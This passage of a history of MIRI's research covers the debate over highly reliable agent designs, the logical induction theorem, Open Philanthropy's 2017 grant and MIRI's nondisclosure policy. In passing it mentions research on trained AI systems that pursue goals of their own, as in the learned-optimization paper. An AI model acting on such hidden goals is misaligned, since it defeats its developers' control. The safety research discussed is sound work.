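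Jessica Taylor had given a fuller account of MIRI's motives earlier that year. She distinguished between reasoning that a system's designers understand and reasoning in parts of the system they don't. AlphaGo's designers understood its training and how it searched through possible moves, but not how its neural network evaluated those moves. As she described it, MIRI worried that the first systems powerful enough to determine humanity's future would be good at planning, and that ordinary AI development would leave that planning in the parts nobody understood, directed at more or less random goals. HRAD was meant to uncover the principles of good planning so that designers could build planning they understood.

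She described other ways the problem might be avoided. People might do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, the well-understood parts of a system might stay in charge without any special effort, or Christiano might find a way to align an AI's planning even if nobody understood how it worked. She also admitted that nobody had clearly argued that MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory, were the right way to find the principles, and thought the choice rested mostly on intuition. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with her had prompted the account, was most sceptical of its first premise. He thought the first decisive systems might plan only within limited domains, as AlphaGo did.

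Soares commented that he would be less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He expected that they could build one without that understanding, and that it would be much harder to align. MIRI was therefore worried that ordinary methods would produce advanced AI before its theory was finished, which is also the case in which Dewey thought the theory was least likely to apply. If deep learning produced advanced AI soon, the danger would be greater and MIRI's theory would be less likely to be ready.

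### If the alternatives fail

MIRI's best answer to this was that the alternatives would not work. If so, a slow bet on theory could be right even if AI is probably close, because the faster bets would be worth nothing. In the discussion under Dewey's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted Christiano's description of the disagreement. Christiano thought his approach had something like an even chance of working, while he understood MIRI's view to be "obviously not". Christiano wanted people to try the easy approaches extensively before asking everyone to support a very hard one. Bensinger replied that they also disagreed about which approaches looked easy.

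Christiano's approach starts with a person who spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do it in milliseconds, and so on. Christiano hoped each system would be smarter than the last and still reason in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

Wei Dai thought the approach might look promising only because so few people had examined it. He also asked how such an AI could compete if its overseer rejected a dangerous but powerful technique that a rival was willing to use. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, down to pseudocode, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. For example, MIRI's ideal predictors had reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He concluded that researchers should work on the difficulties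 both approaches shared before turning to decision theory or self-reference.

Wei Dai replied that HRAD might at least move the field away from systems nobody understands. Another commenter thought both approaches could do that in principle but were very unlikely to, and that MIRI had not given very good arguments that its theory would produce better AI. But Christiano was not opposed to theory, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper in advance.

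How confident MIRI has to be that the alternatives will fail depends on whether one compares whole programmes or additional researchers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advanced AI will arrive within 20 years through deep learning and that HRAD has a 2% chance of helping. If Christiano's approach has a 50% chance, it is 25 times as good a bet, and HRAD would be the better bet only if Christiano's approach had less than a 2% chance. But a donor pays for additional researchers. If 100 people already work on Christiano's approach and ten on HRAD, and each contributes an equal share of their programme's chance of helping, an additional person does more good on HRAD as long as Christiano's approach has less than a 20% chance.

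This makes MIRI's answer easier to defend, but the 2% still assumes that the theory matures. If the chance of that is only one in four, the threshold falls from 20% to 5%. MIRI therefore has to be right about its own chances as well as everyone else's. If every approach is likely to fail, the money might do more good outside technical research, for example in policy or outreach. Dewey noted that he and MIRI might disagree about that too.

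Later events have not settled the matter. Ngo (2026), in the second part of *What just happened?*, argues that Christiano and his colleagues soon moved from the theory behind his approach to engineering, mainly training language models on human feedback. The systems companies later built are therefore an imperfect test of the approach Dewey preferred. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Somebody who expected the practical methods to fail completely would have predicted worse, but MIRI's claim was about systems much more capable than people, and good behaviour in weaker ones doesn't refute it.

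There is less evidence that theory would succeed where other methods fail. In the comments on Ngo's history, one early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that people are developing now. Another commenter replied that only a few people had ever seriously looked for a physics-like theory of intelligence. That is true, but it is also what one would expect if most researchers agreed with Dewey.

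### Four arguments and the time they need

Much of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what HRAD was supposed to deliver. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for it. Their descriptions make it possible to rank the arguments by how much time each needs, though they did not do so themselves.

| Argument | What HRAD has to achieve | What this means for time |
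|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Results that help with some safety problems, without being the best use of effort | Each result can help as soon as it is finished |
| Deconfusion | Much less confusion about agents and reasoning, even without a final theory | Partial progress counts, but nobody knows how much is enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | People have to finish the theory and then build a system with it before others build AGI without it |
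| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly how any AI system will behave | The theory is harder to find, but people could apply it to systems that already exist |

The incidental utility argument suits short timelines best, but it gives no reason to fund HRAD ahead of anything else. Another objection is that the results might help people build AI sooner, which Wei Dai gave as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

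The precise specification argument comes closest to needing decades. Rice and Manheim discussed Dewey's objections under this argument, though they thought he could also be read as arguing against the prediction argument. They made explicit his implicit point that HRAD is irrelevant if somebody builds AGI before the research succeeds. The objection about resemblance is also strongest against precise specification, because the plan depends on people building a different kind of system.

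The prediction argument avoids that difficulty because if a theory covers every kind of agent, it covers neural networks, and nobody has to persuade the field to change direction. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument for HRAD, though some critics, including Dewey, seemed to think MIRI was relying on it. John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, endorsed it. Ngo similarly hoped in 2026 that agent foundations could help align AGI built from ordinary neural networks.

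MIRI's staff usually argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Abram Demski making this argument, and cite Yudkowsky's comparison with trying to send a rocket to the Moon without having invented calculus. The Moon landing came almost three centuries after Newton's laws, so the comparison is better evidence that understanding is necessary than that it comes in time. Still, MIRI's argument did not require a finished theory, which weakens the claim that its work could be useful only if AGI was decades away.

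Critics doubted that partial understanding would be enough. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that an imprecise theory of ideal agents is too many steps removed from real AI systems to help align them. In 2020 Ngo, who had not yet taken up agent foundations, suggested that research on machine learning could reduce confusion too. So the arguments for HRAD that don't depend on having decades either support only a modest claim or rely on a link to real systems that the critics did not accept.

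A researcher who commented on an earlier version of Rice and Manheim's list would take the best alignment plan that was ready when rival projects became too dangerous to ignore. Ideally, nobody would build AGI until there was a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm with a proof, or at least very good evidence, that it met the definition. Failing that, researchers might prove the result for an impractical algorithm and argue informally that a practical one was similar enough. If there was no time even for that, they could at least hope for rigorous models of how a system might fail.

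## Logical induction and the $3.75 million grant of 2017

"Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released in September 2016, proved a theorem about an impractical algorithm. The Future of Life Institute had supported the work with money from 2015. It came out six days after MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. About a year later, the paper helped MIRI win a $3.75 million grant, seven and a half times as large as the first.

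*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) took up the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty and showed why the usual rules of probability don't help with it. Under those rules, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect reasoner must be equally sure of both without calculating anything. People who have not done the calculation need a different standard.

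### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues adapted an old argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who had defended the rules of probability by showing that anyone whose beliefs break them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner doesn't can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bets but considered only bookmakers whose time is also limited.

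"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, which on day *n* might contain everything with a proof of at most *n* characters. The market then sets its prices for the day, and traders place their orders. Each trader is a program that reads the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. Its running time on day *n* may grow only as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, and not as fast as 2ⁿ.

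Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof arrives on the tenth day, the trader has never had more than $5 at stake, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader *exploits* the market, because its possible losses are limited while its possible gains are unlimited. A trader can exploit a market without knowing what a statement means. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and hold shares worth a dollar whichever is true.

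A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Roughly, this means that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time, with a finite tolerance for risk, earns unbounded profits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give this rule in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the logical induction paper.

### A digit nobody can compute

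Claims that a very distant digit of pi is a 7 show how the rule sets a price. Garrabrant and colleagues generated an endless supply of them by choosing the digits with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by the fourth claim the digit is far beyond the reach of any computer. Each claim is easy to write down and is either true or false, but no trader can work out which in time to trade on it.

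Suppose every claim is priced at 50 cents. A trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 claims takes in $500. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it will eventually pay out about $100 and keep about $400. Every unsettled claim puts money at risk, so the trader has to limit its open sales and wait for old claims to settle before selling more, but it has unlimited time to do so. If the price is 2 cents instead, a trader can buy the 1,000 shares for $20 and eventually collect about $100.

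Both strategies fail only when the price is about 10 cents. A trader could still profit at that price if it could quickly tell which digits were 7s, but Garrabrant and colleagues assumed that none can. The prices of new claims must therefore approach 10 cents. Each price stays there until the theorem prover settles the claim, then goes to a dollar or zero.

It is not hard to write a program that gives this answer about pi, or one that detects logical links, such as the fact that a program cannot output both 3 and 4. MIRI reported that its simple methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and that Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both at once. The two Garrabrant papers that the 2016 reviewers received coolly had each dealt with one of the tasks. Soares argued that autumn that noticing the conflict had been the impressive step, and that reviewers could easily miss this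 when they judged how hard each proof was.

### What the theorem guarantees, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can satisfy the rule. On day *n*, the program combines the first *n* traders on a list of all possible traders into one firm and limits how much each can lose. It then finds prices at which the firm gains almost nothing and uses them for that day. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and these prices prevent that.

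Many good properties follow from this one rule, including that a logical inductor can learn to predict facts before they are proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run, with no general proof that it will never output anything else. The only way to check its output on the millionth input is to run it, perhaps for longer than anyone can wait. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. In the long run, by day *n* it assigns a probability close to 100% to the program outputting 0, 1 or 2 on the *n*th input, however long that takes to check. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims because so many earlier ones had turned out to be true.

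A logical inductor also has sensible beliefs about itself. One example involves the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the statement is true and everybody should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and everybody should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided the paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so that there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. On a series of such statements, the price stays extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can tell whether it is slightly above or slightly below. This matters for MIRI's agenda because a machine that designs its successor has to reason about reasoning like its own. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, although Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of this trust for systems that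 rely on proof.

All of this holds only in the long run. For the digits of pi, the price of each new claim is within a cent of 10 cents after some day, but the theorem sets no limit on how late that day comes.

No cleverer program can remove this problem. Suppose a program could take any statement and any target below $1, and name a day after which the price would stay above the target if the statement was provable. Someone could then use it to find out whether any given statement was provable, by searching for a proof while raising the target and checking the price after each deadline. If the statement is provable, the search eventually finds the proof. If not, its price settles below $1 and misses one of the targets. But logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every statement, so no program can name these deadlines. In 2016 an outside reviewer had suspected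 a similar weakness in *Inductive Coherence*, and for logical inductors the weakness is proven.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave no running time for their program, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and possible prices, but they called it "abysmal". Nobody can direct the program to work on one question and ignore the rest, as an agent with a decision to make would need to do. The program is also little help with the decision theory in MIRI's agenda. A logical inductor eventually gives a probability of zero to anything that a program will not do, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its beliefs about the consequences of those actions would be reasonable.

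They did suggest a practical approach, in which a researcher would choose a narrow subject and a set of very simple traders, then use standard optimisation methods to find roughly stable prices. They did not know whether this would work. MIRI pointed to the precedent of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but which led to useful methods of combining predictors. One hoped-for use was teaching machines what people want. If a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumes perfect reasoning may conclude that the player wanted to lose. A theory of limited reasoners would let it conclude that the player had overlooked something.

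Yudkowsky had described stages of progress to Open Philanthropy. Logical induction had reached the second stage, a solution in principle, but not the third, a version that works with real machine learning methods.

Andrew Critch, who developed the theorem with Garrabrant and colleagues, wrote in the slides for a talk that he had not expected a solution of this kind "for at least a decade". He concluded that the same approach might solve other problems that seemed out of reach, such as decision theory. The early result is some of the best evidence that MIRI's theoretical work did not need decades. But this was the problem for which MIRI's researchers had the strongest hunch that a solution existed, and all the work of turning the theorem into a working system remained.

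### The grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support. Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend the money mostly on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. That implies a budget of $2.5 million a year, compared with just under $2.1 million spent in 2017.

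Open Philanthropy made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. It usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that grantees would not depend on it too heavily. It was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and other donors gave more too.

The grant paid slightly less than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016, but it ran for longer. Open Philanthropy also made it sooner than planned, although the machine learning results it had hoped for had not appeared.

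Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the grant. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Machine learning researchers in general considered the reviewer outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It would not usually make such a grant to a laboratory because of one review, but it thought this one significantly strengthened the case it had made in 2016, especially its points about MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views, shared values and early work on the problem.

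The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less concerned that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It had made few grants in AI safety when it had this worry in 2016, and it had since made several more.

| | 2016 grant | 2017 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 for one year | $3.75 million over three years |
| Share of MIRI's budget | About a quarter | About half |
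| Expert opinion cited | Twelve reviewers, mostly unimpressed | One new reviewer, very favourable |
| Open Philanthropy's view of the research | Strong reservations | Still sceptical |
| Twenty-year condition | The point on which its advisers agreed most strongly | No mention |

Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research had changed less than the size of its grants. It wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments "still leaves us skeptical" of the research's value. In 2016 it had doubted both the technical quality of MIRI's work, which it found hard to judge, and the usefulness of the approach. An outstanding researcher's praise for a theorem is good evidence of quality but much weaker evidence of usefulness, since a theorem about ideal prices is no reason to think that a neural network will reason in anything like that way.

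Open Philanthropy neither withdrew nor repeated the twenty-year condition, which was about usefulness. Its advisers may well have still believed it, because nothing about logical induction refutes it and they remained sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy also didn't mention that MIRI's own staff had come to think AGI before 2035 more likely. Its explanation of the grant therefore contains no sign that anybody was counting on a long wait for transformative AI. The money would run out in about 2020, some 16 years before the end of the advisers' twenty-year period.

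### "A nontrivial chance"

Open Philanthropy wrote that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other AI safety research. A funder can believe this and still be sceptical of the research. A project with a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $50 million on average, even though most people who examine it will rightly expect it to fail.

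Without a figure, though, "nontrivial" makes it hard to compare MIRI with other uses of the money. The only figure available from Open Philanthropy's staff was Dewey's 10% estimate for a mature theory. A 10% chance is nontrivial, so the same sort of belief had accompanied both doubts in July about letting MIRI grow and a large funding increase in October.

The case for funding MIRI had become more robust. Robustness makes it less likely that a funder has been taken in, but if the chance of success stays the same, so does the average value of the grant. Open Philanthropy had also found it hard to settle on a figure in 2016, so a small change in the evidence could shift the amount a great deal.

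The weight of one good review depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked, which it did not disclose. Suppose a funder starts with a 5% chance that the research is extremely valuable, and that an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of being excited about it if it is extremely valuable and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the funder asks one such researcher and gets an excited answer, the chance that the research is extremely valuable rises to about 14%. If it asks ten and only one is excited, the chance falls to under 2%. The outside reviewers of 2016 don't count as earlier attempts, because none of them had seen logical induction. But it would help to know whether anyone of similar standing read the paper and wasn't excited by it.

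The other part of the statement, about how different the research was, is more persuasive. Research that doesn't share the field's usual assumptions is worth far more if those assumptions turn out to be wrong, but being different is only useful if they might be wrong. An approach can also be unusual because other people have good reasons to avoid it, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016.

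The argument does not require long timelines. A donor can fully accept the twenty-year condition and still see a nontrivial chance of great value in the cases it doesn't cover. But the argument would give little reason to fund the research to a donor who was almost certain that deep learning would produce transformative AI within 20 years.

### Is one review enough?

Early in 2018, a philosopher of science who studies how funders choose research projects complained about the grant in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The grant was more than double the size of a European Research Council starting grant, which is about €1.5 million and among the most prestigious in Europe. Open Philanthropy had explained its earlier $500,000 grant at length, but it explained this one, more than seven times as large, in only a few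 paragraphs. No journal had published *Logical Induction*, and MIRI's recent publication record was thin. The philosopher wanted a panel of experts to judge both the method and the people, and preferably an open call for proposals, so that MIRI would have to compete with others who might do the job better.

When the philosopher wrote to ask about the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

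Defenders of the grant replied that Open Philanthropy was looking for rare, very large successes, and had said in 2016 that this would sometimes make it look overconfident and badly informed. One argued that an expert panel makes sense in an established field, but AGI alignment had no group of experts, and researchers had not yet agreed on its questions. Most of the case for the grant was in the 2016 explanation, so the 2017 page only had to say what was new. The total was 7.5 times that of the 2016 grant, but the annual amount was only 2.5 times as large.

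The philosopher did not accept that a young field has no standards. Two reviewers are less likely than one to share a blind spot, and Open Philanthropy could have paid in stages or divided the money between two groups. Another commenter opposed a panel but still thought Open Philanthropy owed people a better explanation, since so little seemed to have changed in a year.

The defenders have the stronger argument about panels. Open Philanthropy had in effect used one in 2016, and the result was a small grant. Averaging a panel's opinions favours work that nobody dislikes, and a funder that wants a few great successes may reasonably give more weight to one excellent, enthusiastic reviewer than to several mildly approving ones. But this doesn't explain why outsiders could not see a summary of the reviewer's reasons with the name removed. Open Philanthropy had good cause not to publish them, because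 it lacked permission. Still, a donor deciding whether to provide the other half of MIRI's budget could not tell whether the reviewer thought logical induction would make AI safer, or by when, or simply admired the mathematics.

### The $1,000 bet

Two people had already bet on how Open Philanthropy's opinion would change. In the autumn of 2016, after MIRI's question session on the forum, a long-standing critic told Soares that the review had been about as fair as MIRI could hope for, since two of the people involved, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with the institute before. The critic thought that if MIRI could not convince them, the most likely explanation was that its research was not very good, and that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI sound more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". The doubts about MIRI's approach troubled the critic less, because it seemed wise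 to try a variety of approaches to such an obscure problem. Soares thought he had explained the work badly and expected to do better.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had bet the critic $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would evaluate its research more favourably. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

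The critic conceded the bet after the 2017 grant, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity. The critic took some comfort that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than they had supposed. However, the terms required only a better evaluation than the one in 2016, which the funder could easily give even though it still called itself sceptical.

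## MIRI's undisclosed research, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, as its staff came to think AGI before 2035 more likely, MIRI announced some new and very exploratory lines of research, which it said it would keep private at least until late that year. The staff did not know how far the results might also help people build more capable AI, and they did not want to bring AGI even slightly closer, because that would leave less time for alignment research. They also wanted to spare researchers from having to weigh the dangers of every result. By October, when Open Philanthropy awarded its $3.75 million grant, largely because of one expert's praise for logical induction, MIRI's leaders had already turned much of their attention to this new work.

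In December 2017, MIRI told donors that it was starting new research directions after its view of the strategic situation had changed, and that it would continue its agent foundations work alongside them (MIRI, 2017). The new directions became its largest project and remained so until the end of 2020. Open Philanthropy had given general support, so MIRI could spend the money on them.

### Software as well as theorems

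MIRI first described the programme publicly in a November 2018 post, without technical details (MIRI, 2018). The post appeared under Soares's name, though several staff members wrote parts of it. The ideas fell into three broad themes and came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

The most ambitious line of research was to find new foundations for optimisation, the search for whatever does best on some measure. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work well, but nobody has specified how it works or what goal it pursues. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. MIRI wanted a method that people could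 apply as widely as gradient descent, but whose products they could understand and direct from the start. The method did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

Another theme was to work out which parts of thinking a machine could do in a way that a person could follow as reasoning. Older AI programs had been transparent in a sense, because programmers wrote their rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to them. The remaining theme was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet tried to reproduce on a computer.

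MIRI's staff wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Every Haskell function has a type, which specifies its input and output, and the compiler rejects a program whose types do not match. For example, a function whose type specifies only that it turns a number into text cannot ordinarily read a file as well. These checks suited people who wanted to reason about what their programs would do before running them. They also provided quick feedback, since a program either passes or fails.

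The change also affected whom MIRI could hire. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. It now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, and that hiring more of them would speed up the work. MIRI (2017) had announced the first members of its engineering team that winter, including Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at the company Quixey. Soares wanted people with the ability of a very good Google programmer, but did not ask for a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

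MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists three who joined in the first year, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and eight workshops for computer scientists that MIRI also used to find recruits. By December 2019 the research team had grown by eight, and a ninth recruit was due to bring it to 20. MIRI's spending reached about $7.4 million in 2020, roughly three and a half times what it spent in 2017, with money from Open Philanthropy and private donors.

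### Deconfusion

Soares called the goal of all this work "deconfusion", which he defined as making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example was infinity. At the age of ten he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. At 20 he was no longer confused, because he could learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out, even though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor.

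Soares's main example was Michael Faraday, who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a mathematical language that reduced those pages to three lines of equations. Physicists could then pass the understanding on accurately, and the field grew quickly. Soares thought MIRI was at Faraday's stage.

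Soares tried to show what confusion about AI looks like. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, however powerful the computer it runs on, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot require correct physics, because ancient people reasoned about the world without it. Perhaps it requires a small model of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's ideas about a forest full of spirits should count as one when a chessboard does not. Soares could not answer this, and he took it as a sign that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

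The 2017 programme can be seen as a continuation of agent foundations. MIRI had never expected its theorems to show how to build a safe AGI. Logical induction excited Soares because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. The new programme pursued the same kind of understanding with software and experiments. Soares warned engineers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new work probably would not either. He also reported that while working on the new research he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of one of the agent foundations agenda's problems, that of an agent that must trust successors like itself.

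Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board and ran the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". The idea explains why a group worried about human extinction would spend years studying the probabilities of mathematical statements. It also makes the work very hard to judge from outside, because a donor would struggle to tell whether a team was becoming less confused or only felt that it was. Soares accepted that most outsiders would see the research as only of academic interest, and that the case for it consisted mainly of abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

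Like Yudkowsky's comparison with the Moon landing, Soares's historical examples suggest that such research is slow. More than 30 years passed between Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831 and Maxwell's equations in the 1860s. Soares's other example was Archimedes, whose intuitions anticipated calculus by almost 2,000 years. MIRI hoped to do the equivalent of both Faraday's and Maxwell's work before anybody built AGI.

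### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI announced in the same post that most of its research was now nondisclosed-by-default. It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI kept research private partly to work faster. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares thought researchers would find the important insights sooner if they did not have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He also thought outsiders would lose little, because in his experience readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI's current work, at best, to Faraday's journal, which most scientists could reasonably have skipped while they waited for Maxwell's theory.

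MIRI also withheld research because it feared helping people build more capable AI. Soares explained this by comparing MIRI's insights to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a computer's calculations by returning a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's insights were similar, Soares argued, it ought to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about the theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. If MIRI's insights were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI without making it safer.

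Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear. In 2015 he had been willing to accept AGI sooner in exchange for better theory. His new worry was that other developers might take the part of an insight that made AI more powerful and ignore the rest.

This fear affected the researchers' thinking as well as their publishing. According to Soares, he and others had been shying away from ideas before considering where they might lead. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Soares argued that someone who looks only for ideas that are obviously safe to publish will miss many that are probably safe. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and worry about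 its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

Soares's argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was the researchers' own impressions, and retreats differ from ordinary work in ways other than secrecy. Two years later, when MIRI was considering how to arrange its workplace, it said that small retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and guessed that much of their energy came from their novelty and fixed length. Secrecy may have contributed less than Soares thought.

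He was frank about the costs, and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose ideas that might have speeded up their own work.
- MIRI would get less criticism and fewer suggestions from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, so raising money would be more difficult.
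- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relations with other people.

MIRI planned to work hard at recruitment to offset some of the harm nondisclosure would do to it, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full, and these were why it had not adopted such a policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI cared less about outreach and was less constrained by money. Donations had therefore helped MIRI withhold most of its work, including from its donors.

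The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, and *What I'll be doing at MIRI* describes his research plans and reports that MIRI agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception. Soares commented there that a programme should be public if everybody involved thought it obviously should be, and that the policy existed to help researchers, not to make them jump through hoops.

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, had already found MIRI's secrecy questionable before a former researcher described the rules that applied between colleagues. She responded that it might be justifiable for only some employees to know certain secrets, but that it seemed to her "very extreme" to make people go through an executive because even the existence of a project was too dangerous to mention.

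In 2019, an outside reviewer of AI safety charities argued that MIRI might be silent because it had important secrets, but that it would also be silent if it had produced nothing worth publishing, or if its staff enjoyed believing that their secrets were exciting. The reviewer also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to newcomers. A defender replied that MIRI had been cautious even when it clearly had a result, taking almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. The defender added that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public, and that those who did, such as Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly been unable to see why it would succeed.

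That is a good answer to the suspicion of bad faith but a weaker one to the worry about quality, since the most favourable expert opinion MIRI ever received from Open Philanthropy's reviewers was about a paper it had published. MIRI could also have sought a confidential review, like the one logical induction received in 2016, instead of publishing its work or staying silent about it.

### What MIRI still published

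MIRI continued its agent foundations research throughout these years and published part of it. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Garrabrant and Abram Demski presented the agenda's separate topics as parts of one problem, which is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. Hubinger, Garrabrant and colleagues studied the last of these difficulties in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examines how training can produce a system with goals of its own.

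The policy also made the public work harder to interpret. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives Garrabrant's forecasts of how much progress MIRI would make that year, on its usual five-point scale. He scored the results the following year.

| Topic | Forecast for 2018 | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
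| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation: building an agent or successor that one can trust | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment: keeping an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other alignment research | 2 | 2 |

He scored no topic higher than he had forecast. The scores covered only published work, and more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so a low score could reflect either slow progress or undisclosed progress. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall research progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore lost one of their few regular ways to check the institute's expectations.

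Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, published in 2020, drops the usual assumption that an agent and its surroundings are separate, with a fixed connection between them. The boundary depends instead on how somebody chooses to divide up a situation, which makes it easier to describe an agent that contains smaller agents. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel published the same year, is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can only shift its confidence among those possibilities, which is a serious limitation for a machine too small to hold a complete description of the world.

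### Haste, and a precaution against long timelines

Soares gave no dates in the 2018 post, but he wrote about time in two ways that do not sit easily together.

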